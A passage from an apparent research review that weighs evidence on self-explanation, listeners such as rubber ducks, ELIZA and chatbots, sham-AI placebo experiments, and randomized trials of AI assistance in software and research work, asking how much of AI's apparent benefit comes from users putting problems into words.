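In mathematics the gains are smaller. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) pooled 26 published experiments. On tests given the same day, prompting students to explain improved their skill at familiar kinds of problem by 0.28 standard deviations, their grasp of concepts by 0.33, and their ability to adapt a method to new kinds of problem by 0.46. Nine experiments tested students again after a week to a month. By then the effect on adapting methods was 0.32, but the effects on familiar problems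 and concepts had fallen to 0.13 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. In the seven classroom experiments, the same-day effects were 0.38 for familiar problems and 0.15 for concepts, neither statistically significant.

Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) similarly found that students learning which statistical test to use learned more when they explained the material to themselves, but didn't retain more. Forgetting matters less to a researcher who only needs to understand a bug until it is fixed. The weak classroom results are more worrying, because a researcher at work has no experimenter to make sure the explanations are serious.

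The last row of the table concerns whether people benefit from producing an explanation or just from having one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that early experiments compared explaining with having no explanation, so students might have learned as much by reading one. Its preliminary results favored producing the explanation, as does Bisra's figure of 0.35. But Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe several mathematics studies in which students learned about as much from explanations someone else had written, sometimes in much less time. A researcher may therefore learn about as much from an AI's explanation of a difficult paper as from working one out alone, if the AI's explanation is right.

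### Whether the extra time explains the gain

Chi's rereaders read the passage twice so that both groups would study for about as long, but the explainers still took longer, averaging 2 hours and 5 minutes against the rereaders' 1 hour and 6 minutes. Perhaps any activity that made students study for another hour would raise their scores.

The meta-analyses give only a rough answer about how much of the benefit comes from extra study time. In Bisra's, the effect was 0.72 where the explainers took longer and 0.41 where the times were equal. The difference could be due to chance, since only five of the 69 effect sizes had equal times and 47 had no comparison of times. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also found no significant difference between studies that controlled for time and those that did not, and took this as a sign that explaining does more than add study time. Their estimates are too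 imprecise to settle the question. For familiar kinds of problem, controlling for time was associated with an effect 0.34 lower, which is more than the average effect of 0.28 but was not statistically significant. For adapting methods to new problems, it was associated with an effect higher by about the same amount.

A fairer test gives the comparison group something useful to do while the others explain. *The Effects of Self-Explanation and Practice on Strategy Use* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2011) did this with 75 children in second to fourth grade, who were learning that the two sides of an equation must be equal. Children of this age often fill the blank in 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __ by adding up all the numbers. One group explained why answers were right or wrong, another solved extra problems instead, and a third solved the same problems as the explainers, with no explaining or extra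 practice. The explainers learned more than the third group. Their advantage over the children with extra practice was modest and appeared on only some parts of the test, with effect sizes from about zero to 0.28.

Two other studies from Rittle-Johnson's group first taught every child what the equal sign means, then also used extra problems to match the time spent explaining. They found no benefit from explaining. Aleven and Koedinger found a clearer benefit in geometry, where high-school students justified each step by choosing a principle from a glossary. The effect was 1.31 in an experiment that didn't match the time and 0.61 in one that did. Extra time therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the average gain. For a researcher, the equivalent of extra practice might be running one more test or reading one more paper, and nobody seems to have compared those with writing a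 brief.

### When explaining makes learning worse

Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, propose that explaining works by making people look for a general pattern that covers what they are learning. This helps if the pattern holds. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran two experiments, one about artifacts and one about people, in which participants learned to sort examples into categories. When the pattern behind the categories had exceptions, explaining made participants learn worse, because it encouraged them to apply the pattern too broadly.

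Suppose a researcher does six training runs with a larger batch size, and five of them produce a worse model. Explaining this to an assistant calls for a reason, so the researcher writes that large batches hurt and dismisses the sixth run as noise. But that run might have shown that the real cause was a setting that changed in the other five. Peters argues that scientists overgeneralize by default and that this contributes to failures to replicate published results. If so, having to explain their results would make researchers overgeneralize even more.

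Explaining one thing can also take attention away from another. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite a study of students learning tax law in which prompts about the principles improved their understanding of them, but they did fewer calculations and became worse at the procedures. In a study of children's word problems, those who explained did worse on all three measures.

The most serious difficulty for research is that people may be explaining something false, since a research brief mostly explains reasoning that nobody has checked yet. Three studies compared explaining an answer known to be correct with explaining one's own reasoning before finding out whether it was right. In all three, people learned procedures better from explaining the correct answer. In one, five-year-olds who explained their own solutions did no better than children who explained nothing, because many of the solutions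 were wrong and the children were justifying mistakes.

About a quarter of the students' explanations in Chi's 1994 study were wrong, without apparent harm. Chi and colleagues suggest that a later sentence in the text, which was always correct, could contradict the mistake and let the student repair it. A programmer who can run the code gets a correction nearly as quickly. Someone with a theory about why a model behaves as it does may wait weeks for a correction, and by then may have based several other explanations on the theory.

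### What carries over to research

The effect size of 0.55 measures a difference in test scores and doesn't show that people work faster. Chi's explainers gained 32 points in about two hours, or roughly 15 points an hour, while the rereaders gained 22 points in just over one hour, or about 20 points an hour. Explaining raised the final score but lowered the amount learned per hour, though the rereaders might not have kept up their pace, since a third reading would probably have added less. Scores on a test with known answers also can't be converted into hours of research, because understanding a paper better might save a month on a hopeless experiment or change nothing.

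The participants were mostly students, and the experimenters usually compared them with students who weren't prompted to explain. Researchers who already question each step, as Chi's good physics students did, should gain less from a prompt. The studies of the equal sign also suggest that explaining adds little for people who already understand the key idea. Still, Bisra found no sign that the benefit shrinks with education. The benefit was 0.61 for undergraduates and 0.68 for students in professional programs, although the second figure comes from only four studies.

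The results are most likely to carry over to reading a paper. Like Chi's biology passage, a good paper leaves out steps and is mostly correct, and a later section can expose a wrong guess about an earlier one. The closest evidence comes from three experiments by Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, which Rittle-Johnson and colleagues include in their meta-analysis. Undergraduates learned to explain each line of a mathematical proof using earlier lines or things they already knew, and then understood new proofs better than students without the training. The effect sizes were 0.98 and 1.17 in the laboratory, and 0.41 and 0.35 in a classroom. A researcher who writes out for an assistant why each step of a paper's method follows could plausibly get a similar benefit before the assistant replies, whereas asking for a summary would skip the explaining.

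Less of this research applies to planning an experiment. A researcher can usefully explain the established parts of a plan, such as why a statistical test suits the design or what a control condition rules out. The hypothesis is untested, so explaining it may only make it more convincing. It is probably more useful to explain an earlier experiment that failed for a known reason. In a few studies, students who explained both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong learned more than students who explained only right answers.

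## Experiments with listeners that add little or nothing

In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a placebo, so any benefit of simply taking a pill appears in both groups. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is a listener that gets people to put a problem into words and gives little or nothing back. If people do almost as well with such a listener as with a capable one, the capable one's replies can't be contributing much. To test whether talking helps, an experiment also needs people who work in silence, but most experiments with such listeners didn't include them.

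### A rubber duck against a nodding robot

In *Robot Duck Debugging*, Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023) asked people to think aloud to "Alex" while doing two tasks on a tablet. They recruited 101 people and analyzed the results of 90, excluding the rest because of technical faults. Alex was a giant rubber duck for 30 people and, for the other 60, a humanlike robot that nodded and made noises such as "hmm". The robot timed these responses using either a simple rule about pitch and pauses or a model trained on recordings of human conversations. All participants were told that Alex didn't know the answers.

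One task was a seven-minute quiz in deductive logic. The other was a puzzle about a spaceship crash on the moon, in which people rank 15 items by how useful each would be for survival. The robot made no significant difference to how much people talked, how many logic questions they got right, how long they spent on the moon puzzle or how demanding they found the work. On the quiz, people with the duck answered 8.4 questions on average, and people with the two versions of the robot answered 8.9 and 8.6.

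The participants mostly looked at the tablet, so they may have missed many of the nods, and some found the robot intimidating. In an earlier study by Ramachandran and colleagues, children who thought aloud to a robot did talk and learn more than children without one. But that robot also gave tutoring notes and reminders to keep talking, so it did some of a teacher's work.

Everyone in the duck study talked, so it tests the effect of the listener, not of talking. All three groups could have done better or worse than people working in silence. The study is also a fairly weak test of the listener. With 30 people on one side of the comparison and 60 on the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the average benefit of self-explanation, and would often have missed a smaller one. It also doesn't settle whether having an audience helps, because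 the duck was an audience of sorts. Participants introduced themselves to it before they started.

A better listener might still matter. Three of the developers Starr and Storey interviewed preferred talking to real people. A robot that nods when the speaker's pitch drops can't react to a half-finished thought the way Kleist's sister could.

### A program that turns statements into questions

Parreira and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask general questions, as ELIZA does. ELIZA is a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a therapist who lets the client lead. It uses simple rules to turn whatever the user types into a question or an invitation to go on. If someone types "I am worried about my thesis", ELIZA might reply "How long have you been worried about your thesis?" ELIZA has no information about theses, but unlike a rubber duck, it gives the user something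 to answer.

Psychologists have compared ELIZA with MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a program that draws on a form of psychotherapy. MYLO looks for key terms and themes in the user's text and replies with questions meant to make people aware of conflicts in their thinking. The largest trial, by Bird and colleagues in 2018, had 213 university students. According to *Problem-solving interventions and depression among adolescents and young adults* (Metz, Lewis and colleagues, 2023), the two programs didn't differ significantly in how much they reduced students' distress about their problems or in how far students felt they had resolved them.

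Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) add in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* that the students still rated MYLO as more helpful. They also say that MYLO resolved problems better in an earlier pilot with 48 students, but Metz and colleagues report that this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Bennion's own trial had 112 people aged 51 to 90, each with a current problem that distressed them. The table shows the average distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, of the 94 people who completed every stage.

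| | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| MYLO | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The gap at two weeks was barely significant, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how fully they thought they had resolved the problem. People also spent longer with MYLO (24 minutes versus 15), so its small advantage could come from the extra time rather than from better questions.

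ELIZA's users rated it only 1.4 out of 10 for helpfulness, yet their distress fell by a quarter during the conversation. The typing may have caused the drop, but the trial can't establish this because everyone in it used a chatbot, and people who join a study when something is upsetting them tend to feel better later anyway.

Another of the trial's measures suggests that the fall is partly an artifact. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress over the previous week. In both groups the average score fell from about 28 points at the start of the study to about 20 at the end of the conversation, which people had to begin within 24 hours of getting their login details. A short chat can't have changed the week before it, so people must have answered differently the second time, perhaps because they felt better at that moment or had seen the questions before.

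Personal problems also differ from research problems. Someone worried about a family quarrel already knows most of the relevant facts, and feeling better is part of the solution. Feeling better doesn't fix a failed training run, and the cause may be something the researcher has never heard of. The ELIZA trials suggest that sophisticated questions help little more than crude ones, but they can't show how much a program helps when it knows the answer.

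### Believing that an AI is helping

Any comparison between AI users and people working alone mixes the benefit of putting a problem into words with the effect of expecting help. Experiments with sham AI can separate the two, because participants expect help but solve the problems without explaining them to anyone.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled words to put in order, with 45 seconds for each. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analyzed 255, excluding mainly those who had misunderstood the instructions. They told one group that no system would help, another that a program would adjust the difficulty based on their errors, and a third that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expression through the webcam. Everyone actually got the same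 puzzles. The three groups solved 70.6%, 71.1% and 67.6% of them, and the differences were not significant.

In the second experiment, with 100 recruits and 75 analyzed, each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without, or about 24 puzzles either way. Before each round, they predicted how many they would solve, and the average predictions were 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without. So their average prediction for the AI round was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone.

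Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI. A researcher estimating how much an assistant has helped has to make the same kind of comparison, and one who underestimates their unaided work would see a gain even if there was none.

In the second experiment, people who expected more from the AI also did better with it, relative to their own score without it (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for a real effect of belief. Practice could also explain it, because people who did the AI round second had already practiced and had reason to predict a higher score. Practice can't explain a similar pattern in the first experiment, where each person did only one round. The correlation there was 0.40 in the webcam group and 0.12 in the group with no AI. But if belief had much effect, raising the average expectation should have raised the average score,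 and it did not in either experiment.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did find an effect on performance. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. In half of the 400 trials, a sham AI supposedly adapted the pace to their stress, measured by electrodes on their fingers. In the other half, it was supposedly switched off. Responses took 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI on and 611 with it off, and accuracy was 90.07% against 89.35%.

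Half of the participants had read that the system had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress. They still expected to do better with it, and the description made no reliable difference to their speed or accuracy. Kloft's team then repeated only the questions about expectations in an online study of 90 people. Those who had to prove they understood the negative description still expected the AI to make them faster, but no longer expected it to make them more accurate.

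Speed improved by about 1%. Practice helped more, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the experiment. An effect this small would be negligible next to the gains that researchers report from AI.

In the most recent sham experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of the three rounds, they were told that an AI was assisting. Their expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't click faster or more accurately, or rate the mouse as easier to use. In interviews, several still called it "smoother" or "faster" in one of the AI rounds, and nobody suspected the deception. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as Kloft's.

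On short tasks, then, expecting help improves performance little or not at all, but it considerably improves people's opinion of their performance. Expecting help had little opportunity to make a difference in these tasks, though, because the puzzles appeared on a screen whether or not people felt like doing them. To test whether expecting help gets people to start or persist, as Dan Q suspected, a sham AI experiment would have to let them give up.

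### Question-asking chatbots against a written form

Modern language models can ask much better questions than ELIZA. Several recent studies compare them with a form or journal that covers the same topics but never replies. All the participants type, so their tasks are closer to writing a prompt, but none of the studies uses research tasks.

In *Moving Beyond Review*, Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026) studied 93 vocational students in Switzerland who were writing essays about events at work. Before writing, about half answered questions from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest answered the same questions in plain text boxes. The average score for depth of reflection, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 on an unaided essay the week before to 0.45 with the chatbot, and from 0.28 to 0.47 with the text boxes.

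The students mostly treated the chatbot as a worksheet, and only three of the 45 who used it asked it anything. The rise in scores is hard to interpret because the questions and the marking scheme came from the same theory of reflection, so answering the questions gave students much of what the scheme rewarded. When they wrote another essay up to a week later without the questions, most of the improvement had gone.

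In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. They analyzed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. One group typed in its goals without help. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about background, priorities and constraints. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", a career coach running on Claude Sonnet, in conversations that averaged 22 minutes.

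After two weeks, people rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.45 with the chatbot. Ratings were significantly higher with the chatbot than with no help (d = 0.33), but not significantly higher than with the written questions (d = 0.08). The difference between the written questions and no help (d = 0.24) was not significant either.

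Taken at face value, writing alone produced a gain of 0.32 points, about three quarters of the chatbot's 0.43. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the human share, but it isn't a reliable estimate, because neither the difference between no help and writing nor the difference between writing and the chatbot is distinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with a share anywhere from none to all. The writers also had to spend 20 minutes answering well-chosen questions, which a researcher facing an empty prompt box doesn't have, so the gain attributed to writing includes any benefit from the questions or the extra time.

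The chatbot's clearest addition was that people who had talked to Leon felt more accountable for their goals than people who had filled in the form (d = 0.43). Those who felt more accountable also reported more progress. So a chatbot can produce some of the accountability that seemed to help Russo's students. But Leon was playing a coach who would want to know how things had gone, and a coding assistant doesn't usually ask a week later whether the user ran the experiment.

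In a trial by Soh and colleagues, participants reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a survey. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial and examines its conversations. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the agent did slightly worse than the survey, as those who used it ended up a little less committed to their plans and more doubtful. The survey asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, and doubt was greatest among the people it pressed most often.

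That link is only a correlation. People who were already doubtful may have hesitated more, which led the agent to press them more. Doubt can also be useful. A month later, the agent's users were exploring a wider range of careers than the other group, and a similar effect could help a researcher who had settled on the wrong hypothesis.

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that people were happier after talking to a GPT-4 chatbot about an emotional topic than after writing a journal entry about it, especially when the topic was unpleasant. But the conversations lasted about five minutes and the journal entries took about one, and the experimenters recruited the two groups separately. The study also measured happiness, which is a poor guide to whether someone has thought a problem through.

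In the same study, knowing that something would reply didn't lead people to explain themselves more fully. The first message to the chatbot averaged 13 words and the journal entry 12, with no difference in emotional tone. The students in Neshaei's study likewise wrote about as much per answer to the chatbot (17.5 words) as in the boxes (18.7), and Parreira's participants talked as much to the duck as to the robot.

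All three results count against the idea that an audience alone makes people verbalize more. But none of these listeners was going to do the participants' work, so the participants had nothing to gain by explaining more. A programmer who hopes Claude will fix a bug does have a reason to write a longer description.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

The table shows which conditions each study of talking or writing included.

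| Study | No request to explain | Explaining with no reply | Minimal responder | Modern language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parreira and colleagues | | Rubber duck | Nodding robot | |
| Bennion and colleagues | | | ELIZA, MYLO | |
| Neshaei and colleagues | | Written questions | | GPT-4o |
| Nepal and colleagues | | Written questions | | GPT-4o |
| Heffner and colleagues | | Journal | | GPT-4 |
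| Schimpf and colleagues | Typing in goals | Written questions | | Claude Sonnet |

No study compares all four of the conditions below, and none uses a research task. An experiment that did both would give researchers the same task, such as finding out why a training run keeps failing, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would work in silence. The second would write a full description of the problem in a file that nobody reads. The third would write it to an ELIZA-style program that only asks questions, and the fourth would write it to a strong model.

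The difference between silence and the unread file would be the verbalization benefit. The ELIZA-like program would then add an audience and some prompting, and the strong model would add everything that depends on its abilities, including the instruction benefit.

Participants' expectations would be hard to hold constant. The experimenters could tell the third group that its program was a strong model, but anyone who uses AI daily would notice within a few messages that it wasn't. The experiment would also need many participants. If writing to nobody helps by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as the written questions seemed to in Schimpf's trial, each group needs about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so four groups would take about a thousand researchers. Having each person do several tasks under different conditions would require far fewer people, but someone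 who has just found a bug by writing a careful description may keep composing descriptions in the silent condition, if only in their head.

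## Randomized trials of AI help in research and software work

Several teams have run trials that randomly assign AI assistants to people doing real or realistic work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who study how to design such trials, say that the trials measure the effect of AI "relative to a status quo". That status quo usually includes some verbalizing. Programmers describe bugs in tickets, researchers keep notes and talk to colleagues, and many programmers and researchers already use AI. The measured gain leaves out the benefit of any verbalizing that the control group also does, but it includes the benefit of any extra verbalizing that the AI prompts. How much we can learn from a trial about the human share of the gain therefore depends on what its control group did.

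### Developers who were slower and felt faster

The best-known trial, now mostly of historical interest, was run by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. From February to June 2025, it followed 16 experienced open-source developers as they worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

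A developer who makes this mistake overestimates how long the work would have taken without AI by about half. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. People in the sham AI experiment by Kosch's team also underestimated how well they would do alone.

Typing to an assistant may have distorted the developers' sense of time. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's code-breaking experiment, work seemed about a quarter shorter when people thought aloud than when they worked in silence. If prompting had the same effect on METR's developers, their 19% slowdown would have felt like a speedup of about 10%, which would explain most of the gap between the actual slowdown and the speedup they believed they had. But this is only a guess, because the experiment used short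 puzzles and the developers were comparing whole tasks.

Developers had to describe each task in writing before METR assigned it to a condition, so even in the control condition they had already put the problem into words. How much this helped depends on what they wrote. A careful account of a bug might have given them most of the benefit of a full brief, but a description like "Fix the login bug" would have helped very little.

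After writing the description, developers could still benefit from putting the problem into words. Those allowed to use AI wrote prompts, and each follow-up was another chance to notice a gap in their own reasoning. The trial's estimate of AI's effect includes any benefit from this. The others could still write notes or talk through the problem with a colleague, since METR's rule restricted only AI, but they didn't have to describe it to an assistant.

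The slowdown means only that using AI, including prompting and checking, took more time than it saved overall. Writing the prompts could still have been useful. It might have saved the developers ten minutes of confused thinking, even if they then lost thirty minutes to waiting and correcting. Since there was no overall gain, it makes no sense to ask what share of it came from the human.

The slowdown is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The reanalysis estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average, before accounting for any later progress in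 AI.

### A second trial, with developers reluctant to work without AI

METR began another trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs without a person approving every line. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

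| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both of the later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect. Before learning whether they could use AI, the developers had again described every task and had also estimated how long it would take with and without AI. Estimating a task's length is hard without thinking about its steps, so making these estimates probably gave both conditions a little more of the benefit of planning in words.

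Between the two trials, the returning developers went from working more slowly with AI to apparently working faster, although both trials had the same rule about describing tasks first. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the time with AI fell from 119 minutes to 82, or about 31%. The benefit of putting a thought into words shouldn't have changed much in a few months, but the tools had changed a great deal. If the swing is real, better AI is therefore a more likely cause than better verbalizing. However, the intervals are wide, only ten of the 16 developers returned, and they may have learned to write more useful prompts between trials.

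METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

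The missing tasks would also bias an estimate of the human share upward. Using AI saves 18 hours on a task that takes two hours with it and 20 without, and writing a clearer description is unlikely to account for most of that. If such tasks are missing, AI does less of the work in those that remain, so the same benefit from verbalizing would make up a larger share of the gain.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to work out how much the selection matters. METR's method compares tasks done with and without AI, adjusting for how long developers had expected them to take unaided. Applying this method to all the published data, TFD found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest apparent speedup for any one developer was 25%.

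In a deliberately generous calculation, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data, and got a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference between tasks larger, and no calculation can recover the results of tasks that nobody submitted. Still, the result suggests that the selection METR describes could make the measured effect small even if the real one is considerably larger.

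The times were also hard to interpret for the tasks included in the study. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some produced better code, or more tests and documentation, in one condition than in the other. Others chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so the time they saved didn't measure the value they gained. A later survey by METR (2026) measures speed and value separately. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mainly abandoned the long tasks, the recorded times without AI are too short and understate how much AI helped.

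There is also a bias in the other direction. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before language models existed. Its example is a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and takes them 20 today. Suppose an engineer with AI does this task in six hours. The AI saves two hours compared with the engineer of 2024 and 14 hours compared with today's. The AI does the same work in both comparisons, but the 14 hours also include time saved by making up for skills or habits that people have lost.

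Verbalizing habits could also affect how people perform without AI. Someone who used to write out a plan before coding and now types it only into a prompt may skip the plan when AI is off-limits. The loss of that habit would then look like a benefit of AI. The trial could instead understate AI's benefit for developers like O'Toole, who picked up a habit of precise phrasing from chatting with models and may keep it when working without them.

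### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, an experimenter can give everyone AI and vary the model. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for experiments in which people working with one model compete against people working with its successor. Both groups have to tell an AI what they want, so the difference between their results excludes much of the benefit of putting thoughts into words.

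METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training.) Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

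Fixing the task solves two of the problems with the earlier trials, because developers couldn't hold back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI or use AI to take on a different kind of project. The result is measured in active time, so it shows a saving of human effort, though not necessarily of calendar time.

If typing prompts clarifies the user's thinking equally whichever model reads them, that benefit can't explain why one group was faster. The difference would then come mainly from what the two models did and replied, and how well each used its instructions. Different expectations might also contribute if participants knew which model they had, but the expectation effects in the sham AI experiments were far too small to nearly halve the time a job takes.

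The cancellation is only partial if the better model needs less explanation. An agent that reads the script, runs it and finds the slow part may need one sentence from its user, where a weaker one needs a paragraph about where to look. The better model's user then writes less and benefits less from writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing prompts saves the Opus 4.6 user an hour of muddled thinking over the eight hours, and the Fable 5 user only a quarter of an hour. Without those savings they would need 9 hours and 4.65 hours, a ratio of about 1.9. The measured 1.8 would therefore slightly understate how much more the better model contributed.

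The bias could also run the other way. Users of a better model might get sharper questions from it, or have more time to think about the overall approach and write that down because the model does more of the routine work. But for this to explain the whole result, Fable 5's users would have to gain 3.6 hours more from their own writing in a single working day than Opus 4.6's users did. Nothing in the experiments on self-explanation suggests an effect that large.

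The pilot is good evidence that the model matters, at least on this task. It doesn't measure how much of the help comes from people thinking aloud, because a benefit that both groups receive doesn't show up in a comparison between them. The results would look the same whether writing to any model saved everyone three hours compared with working in silence or saved no time. Measuring that effect would require a third group with no AI, which people are reluctant to join.

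The task also suits an AI agent, which can measure a script's running time after every change and so try many changes without its user understanding why any of them works. A researcher choosing an experiment to distinguish between two explanations of a result has no such number to measure, and their own reasoning presumably matters more there. A comparison of models on that kind of problem might show a smaller speedup, and users might write more to both models.

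### Social scientists with and without Claude Code

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 7, 2026) describes a trial that followed researchers' own projects for six months. The team recruited quantitative social scientists who were not yet using coding agents and gave 400 of them access to Claude Code. Those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

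Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the control group had 560 people and the free access lasted two months. At the end, 82% of the people with free access and 79% of the controls answered the survey. The number of papers rose by an estimated 3.5%, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the two groups' papers about the same on six aspects of quality.

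Papers may still have increased as much as projects did, because the interval for papers just about includes a 14% rise. Six months is also a short time to plan, carry out, write up and submit a study. On the other hand, the researchers reported their own outcomes, and it is much easier to claim to have started a project than to have posted a paper.

Many people in the control group also used AI. A quarter of the group used it for data cleaning, compared with 34% of the researchers given Claude Code. For analysis the figures were 35% and 42%, and for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes in method, they were 28% and 39%. The trial therefore compared people who had free access to a coding agent with people who had to arrange their own AI. By the end, 14% of the control group were paying for the subscription that includes Claude Code, compared with 31% of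 the researchers who had tried it free.

In the survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists that Anthropic ran before the trial, 81% had tried a chatbot and 20% used coding agents, so at least three quarters of those without a coding agent had tried a chatbot. They may not have used one every week, but the control group clearly can't be treated as people who never put their problems into words for an AI. Controls who did describe their problems to a chatbot already had some of the benefit of verbalizing them, and the 14% doesn't include that benefit.

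The free access may have reduced how much some people explained, since a coding agent can open files that a chatbot's user has to describe. Someone in the control group who pasted an awkward regression into a chatbot might have had to put more of the problem into words than a colleague who told Claude Code to "run the robustness checks". Anthropic's trial wasn't designed to measure this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the people with the stronger tool verbalized more.

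AI use also differed only modestly between the groups, by 7 to 11 percentage points for each kind of work. If the whole 14% increase came from the extra tenth or so of researchers who used AI for these steps only because the trial gave them access, those researchers would have had to start well over twice as many projects as they otherwise would have. It seems more likely that people who would have used some AI anyway used it more or for harder work, or that free access changed what people thought they could take on.

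The last possibility is a form of expectation. Social scientists can decide whether to start a project, unlike the participants in the sham AI experiments. Someone who has avoided a project because the data are messy may start it on learning that an agent will clean them, and this would count as an additional project even if the agent turned out to be no help. The result would be more projects without clearly more papers, but real help could look the same after only six months.

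If putting problems into words had greatly improved the researchers' thinking, their papers might have got better, but the grades show no improvement. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit, because many of the papers posted within six months must have been under way before the trial began, the controls were also putting problems into words, and an automated grader could miss better reasoning.

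AI also looks more helpful when adopters are compared with non-adopters than it does in the randomized trial. Anthropic separately followed 248 researchers who had already adopted coding agents. They started 24% more projects than people who hadn't, posted 27% more papers, and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality. In the trial, randomly assigned access produced a smaller rise in projects and no clear rise in papers or quality. The early adopters were probably more productive to begin with, and some may also be better at explaining problems, both to others and to themselves.

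### Taking the AI away

Another kind of trial measures what people can do after they lose access to the AI. If the AI helped mainly by improving their own reasoning, they should keep much of the improvement as long as they go on reasoning the same way, but they should lose it if the AI mainly supplied answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. The control group had no AI. While people had GPT-5, they solved more problems and skipped fewer than the controls. On the last three problems, without it, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%.

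These differences are too large because, as Liu and colleagues point out, their exclusion rule left weak participants in the AI group while removing similar people from the control group. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying GPT-5. The rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only six of the 191 people with AI.

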